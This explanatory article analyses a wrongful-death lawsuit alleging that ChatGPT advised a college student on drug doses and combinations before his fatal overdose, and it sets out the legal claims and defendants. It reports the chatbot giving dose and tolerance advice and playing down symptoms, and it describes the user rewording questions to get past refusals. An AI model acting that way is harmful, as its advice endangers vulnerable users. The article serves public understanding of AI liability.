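# The Nelson Family's Wrongful-Death Suit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman: Claims, Defendants and Remedies

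## Sam Nelson's death and the suit his parents filed

*Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation* is a lawsuit over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. Nelson died on May 31, 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax (a prescription sedative for anxiety) and kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects). On May 12, 2026, his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and her husband, Angus Scott, sued several OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, coached their son in drug use for months and recommended the Xanax on his last night. They want damages and a court order pausing ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI announced in January 2026 that can draw on a user's medical records.

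The complaint sets out what Nelson's parents allege and what they ask for, and no court has yet tested its allegations. It runs to 57 pages and includes screenshots of the chats. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing trade, published the fullest press account of it. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), the January report that first made the death public, predates the suit and is based on 18 months of Nelson's chat logs. The logs came from his mother, so they are not a neutral party's record, but the reporters read them before anyone had drafted a claim around them. The complaint and the logs mostly agree, though some of the differences will matter in court.

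### From refusals to doses

Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023, in his last year of high school, for homework and general questions. His parents knew and were unconcerned. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, they thought it was a kind of advanced search engine. Nelson thought ChatGPT could draw on the whole internet, and he once told his mother that it therefore "had to be right".

In the first drug question in the logs, on November 19, 2023, Nelson asked how much kratom would give him a strong high and added that he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused and referred him to a health care professional. His parents' account of the drug questions starts in January 2024, when they say he began asking how to combine substances safely. In both accounts ChatGPT refused at first, and the complaint reproduces a refusal from April 9, 2024.

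The parents date the change to May 13, 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Nelson was using when he died. They allege that OpenAI rushed the release to beat a Google announcement and gave the model looser instructions about drugs. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises what they say followed: doctor-like advice on doses and interactions, help with obtaining illegal drugs, and suggestions about which drug to take next. According to the complaint, by June 3, 2024, ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps details about a user for later chats, had recorded that Nelson had a problem with several substances. In December, ChatGPT listed the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In May 2025 it offered him two plans for lowering his kratom tolerance, and later that month it adjusted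 a cough-syrup dose for his body weight. Over the whole period, his messages rose from a few dozen a month to about 1,400.

In the logs, whether ChatGPT refused or answered also depended on how Nelson worded his questions. On February 3, 2025, he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him he could not. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" and got a specific figure. SFGATE found other conversations in which he presented his questions as theoretical, or ordered the chatbot to stop dodging and give him numbers. OpenAI had written in a blog post, which the reporters quote, that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows longer. The timing fits the parents' account but doesn't prove it, because over the same months in which GPT-4o replaced the older model, Nelson's chat history grew and he became more practiced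 at getting around refusals.

On May 17, 2025, two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend typing on his account told ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, however, it gave advice on lowering his Xanax tolerance and told him that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom. Nelson then seems to have taken the two together. He asked whether the mixture could blur his vision, and asked not to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned depression of the central nervous system, but told him that what he felt was normal and would probably pass, which it did. Nelson had therefore already heard from ChatGPT that Xanax could relieve kratom nausea before their last conversation on May 31.

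### The last conversation

Nelson had recently told his mother about his drinking and drug use. On May 30 they went to a clinic, where he had a health screening and got a number to call for a psychiatrist's appointment. He stayed up late that night playing video games at the family home in San Jose.

In the logs, he began a conversation by asking about 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, and then said how much kratom he had taken. At 12:21 a.m. he asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?" ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. Under "Your Best Move Right Now," it then suggested cold lemon water and lying down propped up. It also suggested a small dose of Xanax, with a range in milligrams, if the symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. It ended by offering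 more help if he still felt sick after an hour, and named a "Benadryl combo" among the options.

Turner-Scott found him at about 1:45 that afternoon. He was not breathing, and his lips were blue. The toxicology report attributed the death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. His blood alcohol was 0.125 percent, above the usual American driving limit of 0.08.

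Other accounts of the same night differ on who brought up Xanax. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the parents' lawyers, describes an "unprompted and lethal dosage recommendation". Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* says the lawsuit describes the suggestion to take Xanax at all as "unprompted". But Dupré, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, reports from the complaint that Nelson asked whether Xanax could help. So does The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a reprint from the New York Times. In that version, ChatGPT answered "Be careful", said the mixture might be unsafe, and offered a dose "if you're gonna do it anyway".

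The logs settle most of this. Nelson raised Xanax. He did not ask for a dose, though, only whether small amounts would work, so "unprompted" is defensible for the number and wrong for the drug. (The Times puts the exchange at around 3 a.m. rather than 12:21. Three hours is the gap between Pacific and Eastern time, which may be the whole explanation.)

What ChatGPT said about the danger is harder to establish because the allegation varies in strength between reports. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that the parents allege ChatGPT called the combination safe. ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* reports that they allege it gave no warning that the mixture could be dangerous or fatal. The logs, as quoted by SFGATE, contradict both versions. They are consistent with a narrower claim, quoted by Engadget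 from the complaint, that ChatGPT never told Nelson that the combination "would likely kill him". The parents also point out that earlier in the same conversation ChatGPT had described mixing sedatives to reach a nodding state as "how people stop breathing". They treat this as a contradiction, though OpenAI could as easily argue that it was a warning.

The complaint and the logs also differ on his symptoms. As PPC Land reads the complaint, Nelson's condition worsened during the last chat, on May 31, with blurred vision and hiccups, and ChatGPT did not tell him to get medical attention. SFGATE places a question about blurred vision in the May 17 conversation and mentions no such symptom on May 31. He may have had blurred vision both times. If the May 31 symptoms are in the logs, they are some of the parents' strongest evidence, since they would show that ChatGPT missed an emergency as it happened.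 PPC Land also gives the amount of kratom in milligrams, while SFGATE gives the same number in grams. Milligrams is surely a mistake, because ChatGPT treated the amount as excessive.

Nelson's parents and SFGATE disagree about whether he followed ChatGPT's advice. His parents say he died following the "exact medical advice" GPT-4o had given. SFGATE says he did not follow it, because the advice applied only if he had not been drinking, and he had. Both accounts are incomplete. He took the drug ChatGPT had suggested, but after drinking, which ChatGPT had told him to rule out and had not asked about. SFGATE does not say how much Xanax he took, so we cannot tell from its report whether he kept to the dose.

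The reports disagree even about his year at university. PPC Land says he had just finished his freshman year, CBS News calls him a rising sophomore, Dupré a sophomore and Engadget a junior. SFGATE, which gives the most specific dates, reports that he left high school in spring 2023, started at Merced that autumn and had just completed his second year. The discrepancy doesn't affect the legal claims, but it shows how loosely the press has handled the details.

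### The parents, their lawyers and OpenAI's reply

Turner-Scott is an attorney. Angus Scott is Nelson's stepfather, according to SFGATE, CBS News and ABC15, although several other reports call the couple his parents. The distinction matters because California law limits which relatives may sue over a death.

Nelson's parents did not set out to sue. A few weeks after he died, Turner-Scott opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details and found a ChatGPT conversation. She estimated that she spent more than 40 hours reading the account, and in January 2026 SFGATE reported that she didn't have the energy to take OpenAI to court. Soon after that report, she heard from Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that had helped bring the first suit against a chatbot company over a user's death, that of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. According to the Times report in The Star,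 the couple hesitated, and Turner-Scott remarked that in many lawsuits "it's just the lawyers who win". Jain told them that while their son was using ChatGPT, OpenAI had made it more engaging and less likely to follow its own safety guidelines, and that the company had just announced ChatGPT Health. She argued that a suit might change OpenAI's course, which publicity had failed to do. After the Setzer litigation, Character.AI, the company whose chatbot he had used, barred children from its chatbots.

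Two other legal teams joined hers. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, brings product-liability cases against technology companies. The Tech Accountability & Competition Project is a Yale Law School clinic in which students work under a supervisor, in this case David Dinielli. Bergman told the Daily Journal, in *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026), that this is the first of several cases of a new type. The earlier suits alleged harm from a chatbot that coached suicide or fed delusions, while this one alleges harm from false medical information.

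OpenAI has responded publicly twice. In January a spokesperson, Kayla Wood, called the death heartbreaking and said that the company's models are designed to give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage people to seek real-world support. OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record. In May another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the exchanges took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that OpenAI has kept strengthening its safeguards with advice from clinicians. The company also told Scripps News, in a report carried by ABC15, that ChatGPT had at first refused Nelson and gave the information only after further prompts.

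These press statements are not legal answers, but they show some of OpenAI's position. The company accepts that the conversations happened. It stresses the first refusal and Nelson's persistence, which suggests a defence based on his own conduct. The retirement of GPT-4o helps OpenAI mainly against the demand for court orders about the future. It does not show that the model was safe in May 2025. Turner-Scott made much the same point when she told Scripps News, in a report carried by ABC15, that the company had called the 4o model safe too.

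### The nine causes of action

A cause of action is a legal claim with its own elements, which the plaintiff must prove. PPC Land lists nine causes of action in the complaint and describes only the negligent-undertaking claim as being against Altman personally. The Daily Journal describes the product-liability, negligence, wrongful-death and unfair-competition claims collectively as being against OpenAI and Altman, without specifying which defendants each claim names. The middle column below follows the Daily Journal's summary.

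| Cause of action | Against | What the parents must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability: defective design | OpenAI and Altman | ChatGPT is a product with an unsafe design, and the design was a substantial factor in the death, however careful its maker was |
| Strict product liability: failure to warn | OpenAI and Altman | Ordinary users would not have recognised a known or knowable danger, and the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the death |
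| Negligence: defective design | OpenAI and Altman | The defendants designed ChatGPT with less care than a reasonable company would have used, and this contributed to the death |
| Negligence: failure to warn | OpenAI and Altman | The defendants knew or should have known of the danger, and a reasonable company would have warned of it |
| Negligence: unauthorised practice of medicine | OpenAI and Altman | ChatGPT's advice broke a law meant to protect people like Nelson from this kind of harm, and the breach contributed to the death |
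| Violation of the Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI and Altman | The business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and it cost the plaintiff money or property |
| Negligent undertaking | Altman personally | Altman took on a task meant to protect users, did it carelessly, and Nelson came to harm as a result |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI and Altman | A wrongful act caused the death, and the plaintiffs are relatives whom the law allows to recover for their own losses |
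| Survival action | Whoever is liable on the underlying claims | Nelson had a claim of his own before he died, and the plaintiff has the legal standing to carry it on |

Several of the claims overlap. The wrongful-death claim and the survival action determine who may collect damages, and for which losses, if the parents prove one of the liability claims; they allege no separate misconduct. The two design claims rest on the same facts, but only the negligence claim requires proof that OpenAI was careless. The same is true of the two warning claims. Lawyers plead overlapping claims because a judge may reject one legal theory and keep another. If the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product, for instance, the strict-liability claims would fail, but a negligence claim could still go forward.

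### What follows a complaint

The court had not yet given the case a number when the parents filed. Plaintiffs must next serve the complaint, or formally deliver it, to each defendant, who then normally has 30 days to respond. A defendant in California often responds with a demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. The judge rules on a demurrer without hearing evidence, so a decision to let a claim proceed would not establish what ChatGPT did to Nelson. If a claim fails, the judge will often let the plaintiffs rewrite it.

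For the claims that remain, the defendants file an answer that admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. When the Scotts sued, OpenAI had filed only one such response in the death and injury suits against it, according to the Times report in The Star. That suit concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI argued that its technology had not caused the death, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that an order forbidding it to discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment.

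Discovery follows, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The parents can seek OpenAI's internal safety-testing records, and OpenAI can seek Nelson's complete logs and medical history, including any evidence of how much he took and when. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, where the parents must generally show that their version is more likely true than not, and the loser can appeal. The parties can settle at any stage, as those in the Setzer case did, and a settlement usually leaves the legal questions undecided.

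Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council ordered suits over GPT-4o from several counties to be coordinated in a single San Francisco proceeding, JCCP 5431, titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Coordination lets one judge manage the shared questions before trial, while each family keeps its own claim and must prove its own facts. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

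## The OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants

The parents appear to have sued Sam Altman and four OpenAI companies: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Group PBC. PPC Land names all five defendants, but other lists are shorter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) mentions only the Foundation and Altman, and a case list from the parents' own lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project omits OpCo. But that list also omits OpCo from *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), even though the caption, which names the parties on the first page, includes it. The caption of *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in the same court a month before the parents' suit, has the same five names as PPC Land's list.

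On July 1, 2026, two of the parents' three legal teams signed a complaint for another ChatGPT user, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, whose caption gives OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpCo. If the Nelson caption does the same, the parents have sued three companies, not four. But the Lines caption is almost certainly mistaken. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California political-disclosure form signed that January, lists OpCo as an existing company, 99 percent owned by OpenAI Global, LLC. The judge who coordinated the California suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also listed OpCo and Group PBC separately. Such an error would do the parents little harm, because California judges readily let plaintiffs correct a defendant's name and the two-year limit for suing over Nelson's death runs until May 31, 2027.

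### What each company does

The table lists the roles that plaintiffs assign to each company. The roles of the three older companies come from *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the amended complaint over Adam Raine's death, and Group PBC's role comes from PPC Land. The last column relies on OpenAI's own account of its structure and on a disclosure it filed in November 2025 in Elon Musk's suit against Altman. *OpenAI corporate structure*, by the Wikimedia contributor Domdomegg, quotes that disclosure company by company.

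| Company | Role according to plaintiffs | Place in the group since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Governs the organisation, sets its safety mission and publishes the Model Spec, the public description of how models should behave | Nonprofit at the top; appoints Group PBC's directors |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Answers for the earlier companies as their successor | Main for-profit company |
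| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core technology, including GPT-4o | Subsidiary of Group PBC |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Built, marketed and sold ChatGPT | Operating company, four levels below Group PBC |

Someone outside OpenAI cannot tell which of its companies employed the safety testers or owned the model, and a plaintiff who guesses wrong may lose to the defence that a different company was responsible. California also generally requires a negligent defendant to pay only its own share of the damages for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship, so any share the jury assigned to a company that was not sued could go unpaid.

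Strict product liability gives plaintiffs another reason to name companies that never dealt with users. Under a test that goes back to *Kasel v. Remington Arms* (1972), a company can be liable if it profited directly from the product, played a necessary part in bringing it to market and had real influence over how others made or distributed it. The Raines' lawyers probably had that test in mind when they wrote that Holdings "directly profits" from GPT-4o. Holdings is still the least certain of the four. The disclosure identifies it only as a subsidiary. Musk's original complaint described its members as another company and various individuals, so it sounds more like an investment vehicle than an owner of software.

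The Foundation has a better defence than OpCo. A parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's wrongs merely because it controls the subsidiary, so Nelson's parents must point to something the Foundation itself did. Their best example is the Model Spec, which they blame for loosening ChatGPT's instructions on drugs. They could also cite the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These keep OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit and let it halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But Delaware set those conditions five months after Nelson died, and OpenAI's board created the committee two weeks after GPT-4o's launch. The conditions are therefore better evidence that the Foundation could carry out a court order now than that it acted carelessly in May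 2024.

Some later plaintiffs have sued more of the OpenAI companies. *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal case in Florida, adds as defendants OpenAI Global and the former OpenAI, LLC, which was directly below OpCo in the 2025 disclosure.

### The restructuring and successor liability

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit side became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27 percent, while current and former employees and other investors hold the rest. Altman sits on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

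Group PBC did not exist when Nelson died, so the parents sue it as a successor, a company legally responsible for an earlier one's conduct. A company that buys another's assets does not ordinarily take on its liabilities. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), the California Supreme Court set out four exceptions: the buyer agreed to assume the liabilities, the deal amounted to a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the purpose of the transfer was to escape the seller's debts. The court then added a fifth for defective products. Ray had fallen from a ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The court let him sue the company that went on making the same ladders under the same name, because the sale had destroyed his remedy against the first maker, and the second could spread the cost of injuries over its customers and was benefiting from the first maker's reputation.

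The parents would not need these exceptions if OpenAI had converted an existing company into Group PBC, because under Delaware law a converted company remains the same legal person and keeps its debts. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the existing for-profit subsidiary "will be converted into a newly formed PBC". That sounds like a legal conversion, but the November disclosure lists Holdings, OpenAI Global and OpCo as separate companies below Group PBC. It is therefore unclear which company OpenAI converted, if any, though it was evidently not OpCo.

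OpCo's survival makes the successor claim harder to win but also less important, because the parents can still sue the company that they say built and sold ChatGPT. That company does not appear to be an empty shell. The California form lists $61 billion beside OpenAI Global's stake, apparently as its capital contribution. Unless Group PBC agreed to take over OpCo's liabilities, it has a fair chance of escaping the damages claims. Group PBC would have more difficulty avoiding the requested order on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced after the restructuring. OpenAI may resolve the whole question by agreeing that one solvent company will pay any judgment, as corporate groups often do.

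### Three routes to personal liability

A plaintiff can try to hold a chief executive personally liable by showing that he took part in the company's wrongdoing, that he carelessly performed a protective task he had taken on, or that the court should disregard the legal separation between him and the company. Running a company does not by itself make him liable for everything it does wrong.

Personal participation has the firmest basis in California law. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman installed outdoor lights at her condominium after a burglary, and the residents' board ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder attacked her on the first night without the lights. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally as well as the association. A director or officer can be liable if he authorised, directed or took part in the harmful act, or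 if he knew or should have known of a danger under his control and carelessly failed to deal with it. The plaintiff must also show that a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

The Lines complaint is the best available guide to how the Nelson parents plead their claims against each defendant. Its negligent-undertaking count refers to "Sam's death", although Lines survived, so the lawyers evidently copied at least that count from the Nelson case. All five of its product-liability and negligence counts are brought against every defendant, and each includes an allegation that Altman personally rushed GPT-4o to market. The unfair-competition count is brought against the companies alone. If the same is true of the Nelson complaint, the Daily Journal's summary is wrong to include Altman in that claim.

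The suit brings one count, negligent undertaking, against Altman alone. The lawyers may have added it because strict product liability is hard to apply to an individual. Altman did not personally sell ChatGPT, and he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which makes it hard to argue that he profited directly from the product.

The same fact would probably defeat the third route, piercing the corporate veil. A court pierces the veil when a company and its owner are so united in interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and when treating them as separate would be unjust. Usually, the owner has paid personal bills from the company's account or left the company without enough money to meet its debts. Lines's lawyers allege nothing of the kind, and PPC Land reports no such allegation from Nelson's parents.

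The lawyers also have reasons to name Altman whichever theory wins. David Dinielli of the Yale clinic said in the Tech Justice Law press release that Altman's rise "should not be without personal cost". Altman may pay little himself, since Delaware law lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith. But California courts often shield top executives from questioning under oath when they have no personal knowledge of a dispute, and Altman will find that protection much harder to claim as a defendant whose own decisions are at issue. What he knew could also affect punitive damages against the companies.

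### The launch of GPT-4o

According to the parents' account in PPC Land, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the release to May 13 after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on May 14. The parents say this cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

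The dates are public record. The motive has some support in the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's conference and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report that relied on unnamed OpenAI employees. One of them said that colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", a line that plaintiffs have quoted ever since. The parents also quote OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, as calling the schedule "squeezed". But the Post also reported that the team's representative said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, and that a company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

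Some quotations in the Lines complaint concern other events. The lawyers quote a tester from an April 2025 Financial Times article who called the reduced schedule "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but that tester was working on o3, a later OpenAI model. They also cite Bloomberg as saying that Altman "infuriated" Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, by rushing launches, but that article dates from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out. PPC Land mentions neither quotation in its account of the Nelson complaint, so the parents may not have made the same mistakes.

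The most important allegation against Altman, that he "personally overruled" the safety team, has the least support. Lines's lawyers cite press sources for much of the launch story but none for this claim. Fortune (2025) reported a similar claim from an earlier suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, in which the plaintiffs alleged that he "personally overrode safety objections". The Raines' lawyers also sued ten unidentified employees for overriding recommendations to delay the launch, which suggests that they did not think Altman had acted alone. In discovery, the parents can demand internal messages that could prove or disprove the allegation.

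The departures are only loosely connected to GPT-4o. Sutskever resigned the day after the launch and publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Jan Leike, who co-led a team with him on controlling future AI systems, left within days. Leike wrote in posts that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," but he was describing a long-running disagreement over priorities and did not mention GPT-4o. The parents also quote William Saunders, a research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left OpenAI in February 2024 and could not have seen the final week of testing.

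Testimony from the *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026 may be more useful to the parents because witnesses gave it under oath. According to Lines's lawyers, former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Former director Helen Toner testified that he had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. California's rules of evidence generally forbid using past misconduct to show that a person probably repeated it. A judge could still admit the testimony for another purpose, such as showing that Altman knew what the review process required.

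### Applying negligent undertaking to Altman

California courts take the rule from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The defendant must have undertaken, paid or unpaid, to provide services to someone else that he should have recognised as necessary to protect third persons. He must have failed to use reasonable care, and physical harm must have resulted. The plaintiff must also show at least one of the following:

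- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of harm
- he had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person
- the other party or the injured person relied on his undertaking

In this case the services would be the safety work on GPT-4o, OpenAI would be the party receiving them, and Nelson would be the third person.

To support the undertaking claim, Lines's lawyers plead that OpenAI had given safety testing to specialist teams, that nobody expected Altman to be substantially responsible for it, and that he "voluntarily assumed leadership" of the work in order to beat Google. They plead his earlier lack of responsibility "on information and belief", the usual formula for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove. Elsewhere in the complaint, they allege that Altman, as chief executive, personally directed GPT-4o's safety policies. The two allegations are hard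 to reconcile. If safety was already part of his job, he took on nothing new in May 2024, and if it wasn't, the lawyers need evidence that he did more than set a deadline. California allows alternative pleading, so the conflict needn't defeat the claim at the outset, but it gives OpenAI an obvious argument at trial.

Liability also depends on the scope of the undertaking. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, a part-owner of the manufacturer, because it had researched the safety of silicones. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because Dow Chemical had helped with research on silicone compounds but had not undertaken to make implants safe. Altman can similarly argue that he decided when to release GPT-4o and left the testing to others. The parents will answer that, unlike Dow Chemical, he controlled how much testing the testers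 could do.

**Protection of third persons.** The parents should have little trouble establishing this element. A company tests a chatbot before release partly to protect its future users, and Altman could hardly deny knowing that.

To show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, the parents would compare the one week it spent evaluating GPT-4o with the six months it spent on GPT-4. OpenAI can reply that GPT-4o needed less testing because it was built on familiar technology, and that its team finished the tests. Lines's lawyers add that Altman's schedule left only days to write and check the Model Spec, which they say normally takes months. That comparison is weak because OpenAI had never published a Model Spec before May 2024, though an internal predecessor might provide a benchmark.

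**Increased risk.** In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), developers had agreed to install a traffic signal at a dangerous intersection, and a man was hurt in a collision there before they did it. The California Supreme Court held that they had not increased the risk, since the intersection was no more dangerous than if they had never promised anything. If the allegations are true, Altman, unlike the developers, left users worse off than if he had not intervened, because the safety teams would otherwise have had months.

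The parents must still connect the lost testing time to this particular danger. The preparedness tests covered subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model's power to persuade, so more weeks of them might have revealed nothing about Xanax and kratom. Broader red teaming could have revealed the danger, especially if testers had run long conversations in which a user kept pressing for doses. The parents need to show that Altman cut this kind of testing.

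Lines's lawyers rely on increased risk and on a duty that Altman took over from OpenAI. They do not plead reliance, which would be difficult to show for a user who had probably never heard how OpenAI divided up its safety work. To decide whether a defendant took over a duty, many American courts ask whether the defendant replaced the other party's efforts or only added to them. OpenAI's teams still ran the tests in May 2024, so Altman would argue that he did not replace them. The parents' best reply is that he took away the teams' power to decide when testing was finished.

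Nelson died 383 days after the launch, and that delay is probably the biggest obstacle for the count. OpenAI had more than a year of real conversations to learn from, and Lines's lawyers themselves describe updates to GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025. Altman can argue that others had ample time to find and fix any problems missed because of his schedule. The parents could try to answer this argument with the Model Spec. According to PPC Land, they allege that OpenAI's new instructions told the model to "inform - not influence" users about drugs. If Altman's haste produced that instruction, and if it still shaped ChatGPT's answers in May 2025, his decision kept affecting users long after the launch. Otherwise, the year of inaction is mainly evidence against the companies, or against Altman under *Frances T.* if he learned of the danger then and did nothing.

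### The Character.AI founders and the exposure of other officers

In an earlier chatbot case, the parents' lawyers succeeded in keeping the company's founders as defendants. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let the case proceed against all of them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) presents the decision as a warning to all founders.

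Even on the winning lawyers' account, though, the ruling on the founders was about jurisdiction. A Florida court had to decide whether it had power over two people based elsewhere, and it held that their personal involvement in the product was enough. Altman lives in California, so a San Francisco court has power over him whatever his role in the product. This difference also helps explain why Florida's attorney general, who has sued Altman there, uses the complaint's section on jurisdiction to allege that he participated personally. *Garcia* shows that a judge may take allegations about a founder's hands-on role seriously, but the court did not decide whether such a role makes a founder liable for a user's death, and a Florida federal ruling does not bind a California court.

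If setting a release date counted as undertaking the company's safety duties, almost any executive who had shortened a test schedule could face a personal claim after an injury. Car makers, drug companies and software firms all make such decisions, and a judge will probably want a narrower rule. The lawyers seem to have anticipated this, since they claim that Altman took over a job that belonged to other people, overrode their advice and did the job badly, rather than that he was careless in running OpenAI generally. Few executives do that, and those who do are already exposed to personal liability under *Frances T.* when someone is physically hurt. The negligent-undertaking count therefore adds little to the ordinary negligence claims. A judge who found the allegations sufficient could let those claims proceed against Altman and dismiss the negligent-undertaking count without changing much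 about what the parents have to prove.

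## Whether ChatGPT is a product, a service or speech

If the judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the parents could lose their negligence claims over design and warnings as well as their two strict-liability claims, even though service providers must also take reasonable care. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the same four kinds of claim against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, because the plaintiffs had based all four on product-liability law. She let a separate claim of ordinary negligence proceed. PPC Land's list of the Nelson claims doesn't include ordinary negligence, although a judge would probably let the parents add it.

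A ruling that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech could hurt the family's case more, because it would threaten every claim that depends on what ChatGPT told Nelson, including the one about practising medicine.

In California, whether something is a product is a question of law, so a judge decides it rather than a jury. OpenAI can therefore raise it on a demurrer, before the parents have seen any internal documents.

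### What counts as a product

Kuhl took her definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Intangible things such as electricity can also qualify if they are distributed and used in much the same way. Services are not products, even when customers pay for them.

The distinction between products and services comes from the problems that strict liability was meant to solve. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the bottler should pay even if she could not prove carelessness. The court adopted his view in 1963. Buyers of factory goods often had no contract with the manufacturer, could not inspect what they bought and could not find out what had gone wrong. The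 manufacturer could prevent injuries more easily and could spread their cost over all its customers. Someone who hires a doctor or an accountant usually deals with that person directly and gets work shaped to their own needs, so courts ask whether the work was careful.

ChatGPT fits neither description well. Nelson had his own account and got answers written for him, as a client would. But he could no more inspect GPT-4o than the waitress could inspect the bottle, and an outsider would struggle to show which training decision produced a given answer. OpenAI can also spread the cost of injuries widely. The Star reports that some 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness when the company announced ChatGPT Health. Kuhl thought this kind of reasoning was too broad, writing that if easier proof, safer behaviour and cost-spreading were enough, nearly every injury claim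 would become a product claim.

### The plaintiffs' argument and OpenAI's reply

Plaintiffs in the ChatGPT suits argue that OpenAI distributes ChatGPT to the mass market with the same design for everyone, and that this design, rather than any idea ChatGPT expressed, caused the harm.

Nobody seriously disputes the mass distribution, but it does little to show that ChatGPT is a product, since banks and phone companies also serve millions of people. Some plaintiffs add that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product. Kuhl rejected the same argument about social media, reasoning that the words a company uses in its business dealings do not settle the legal question.

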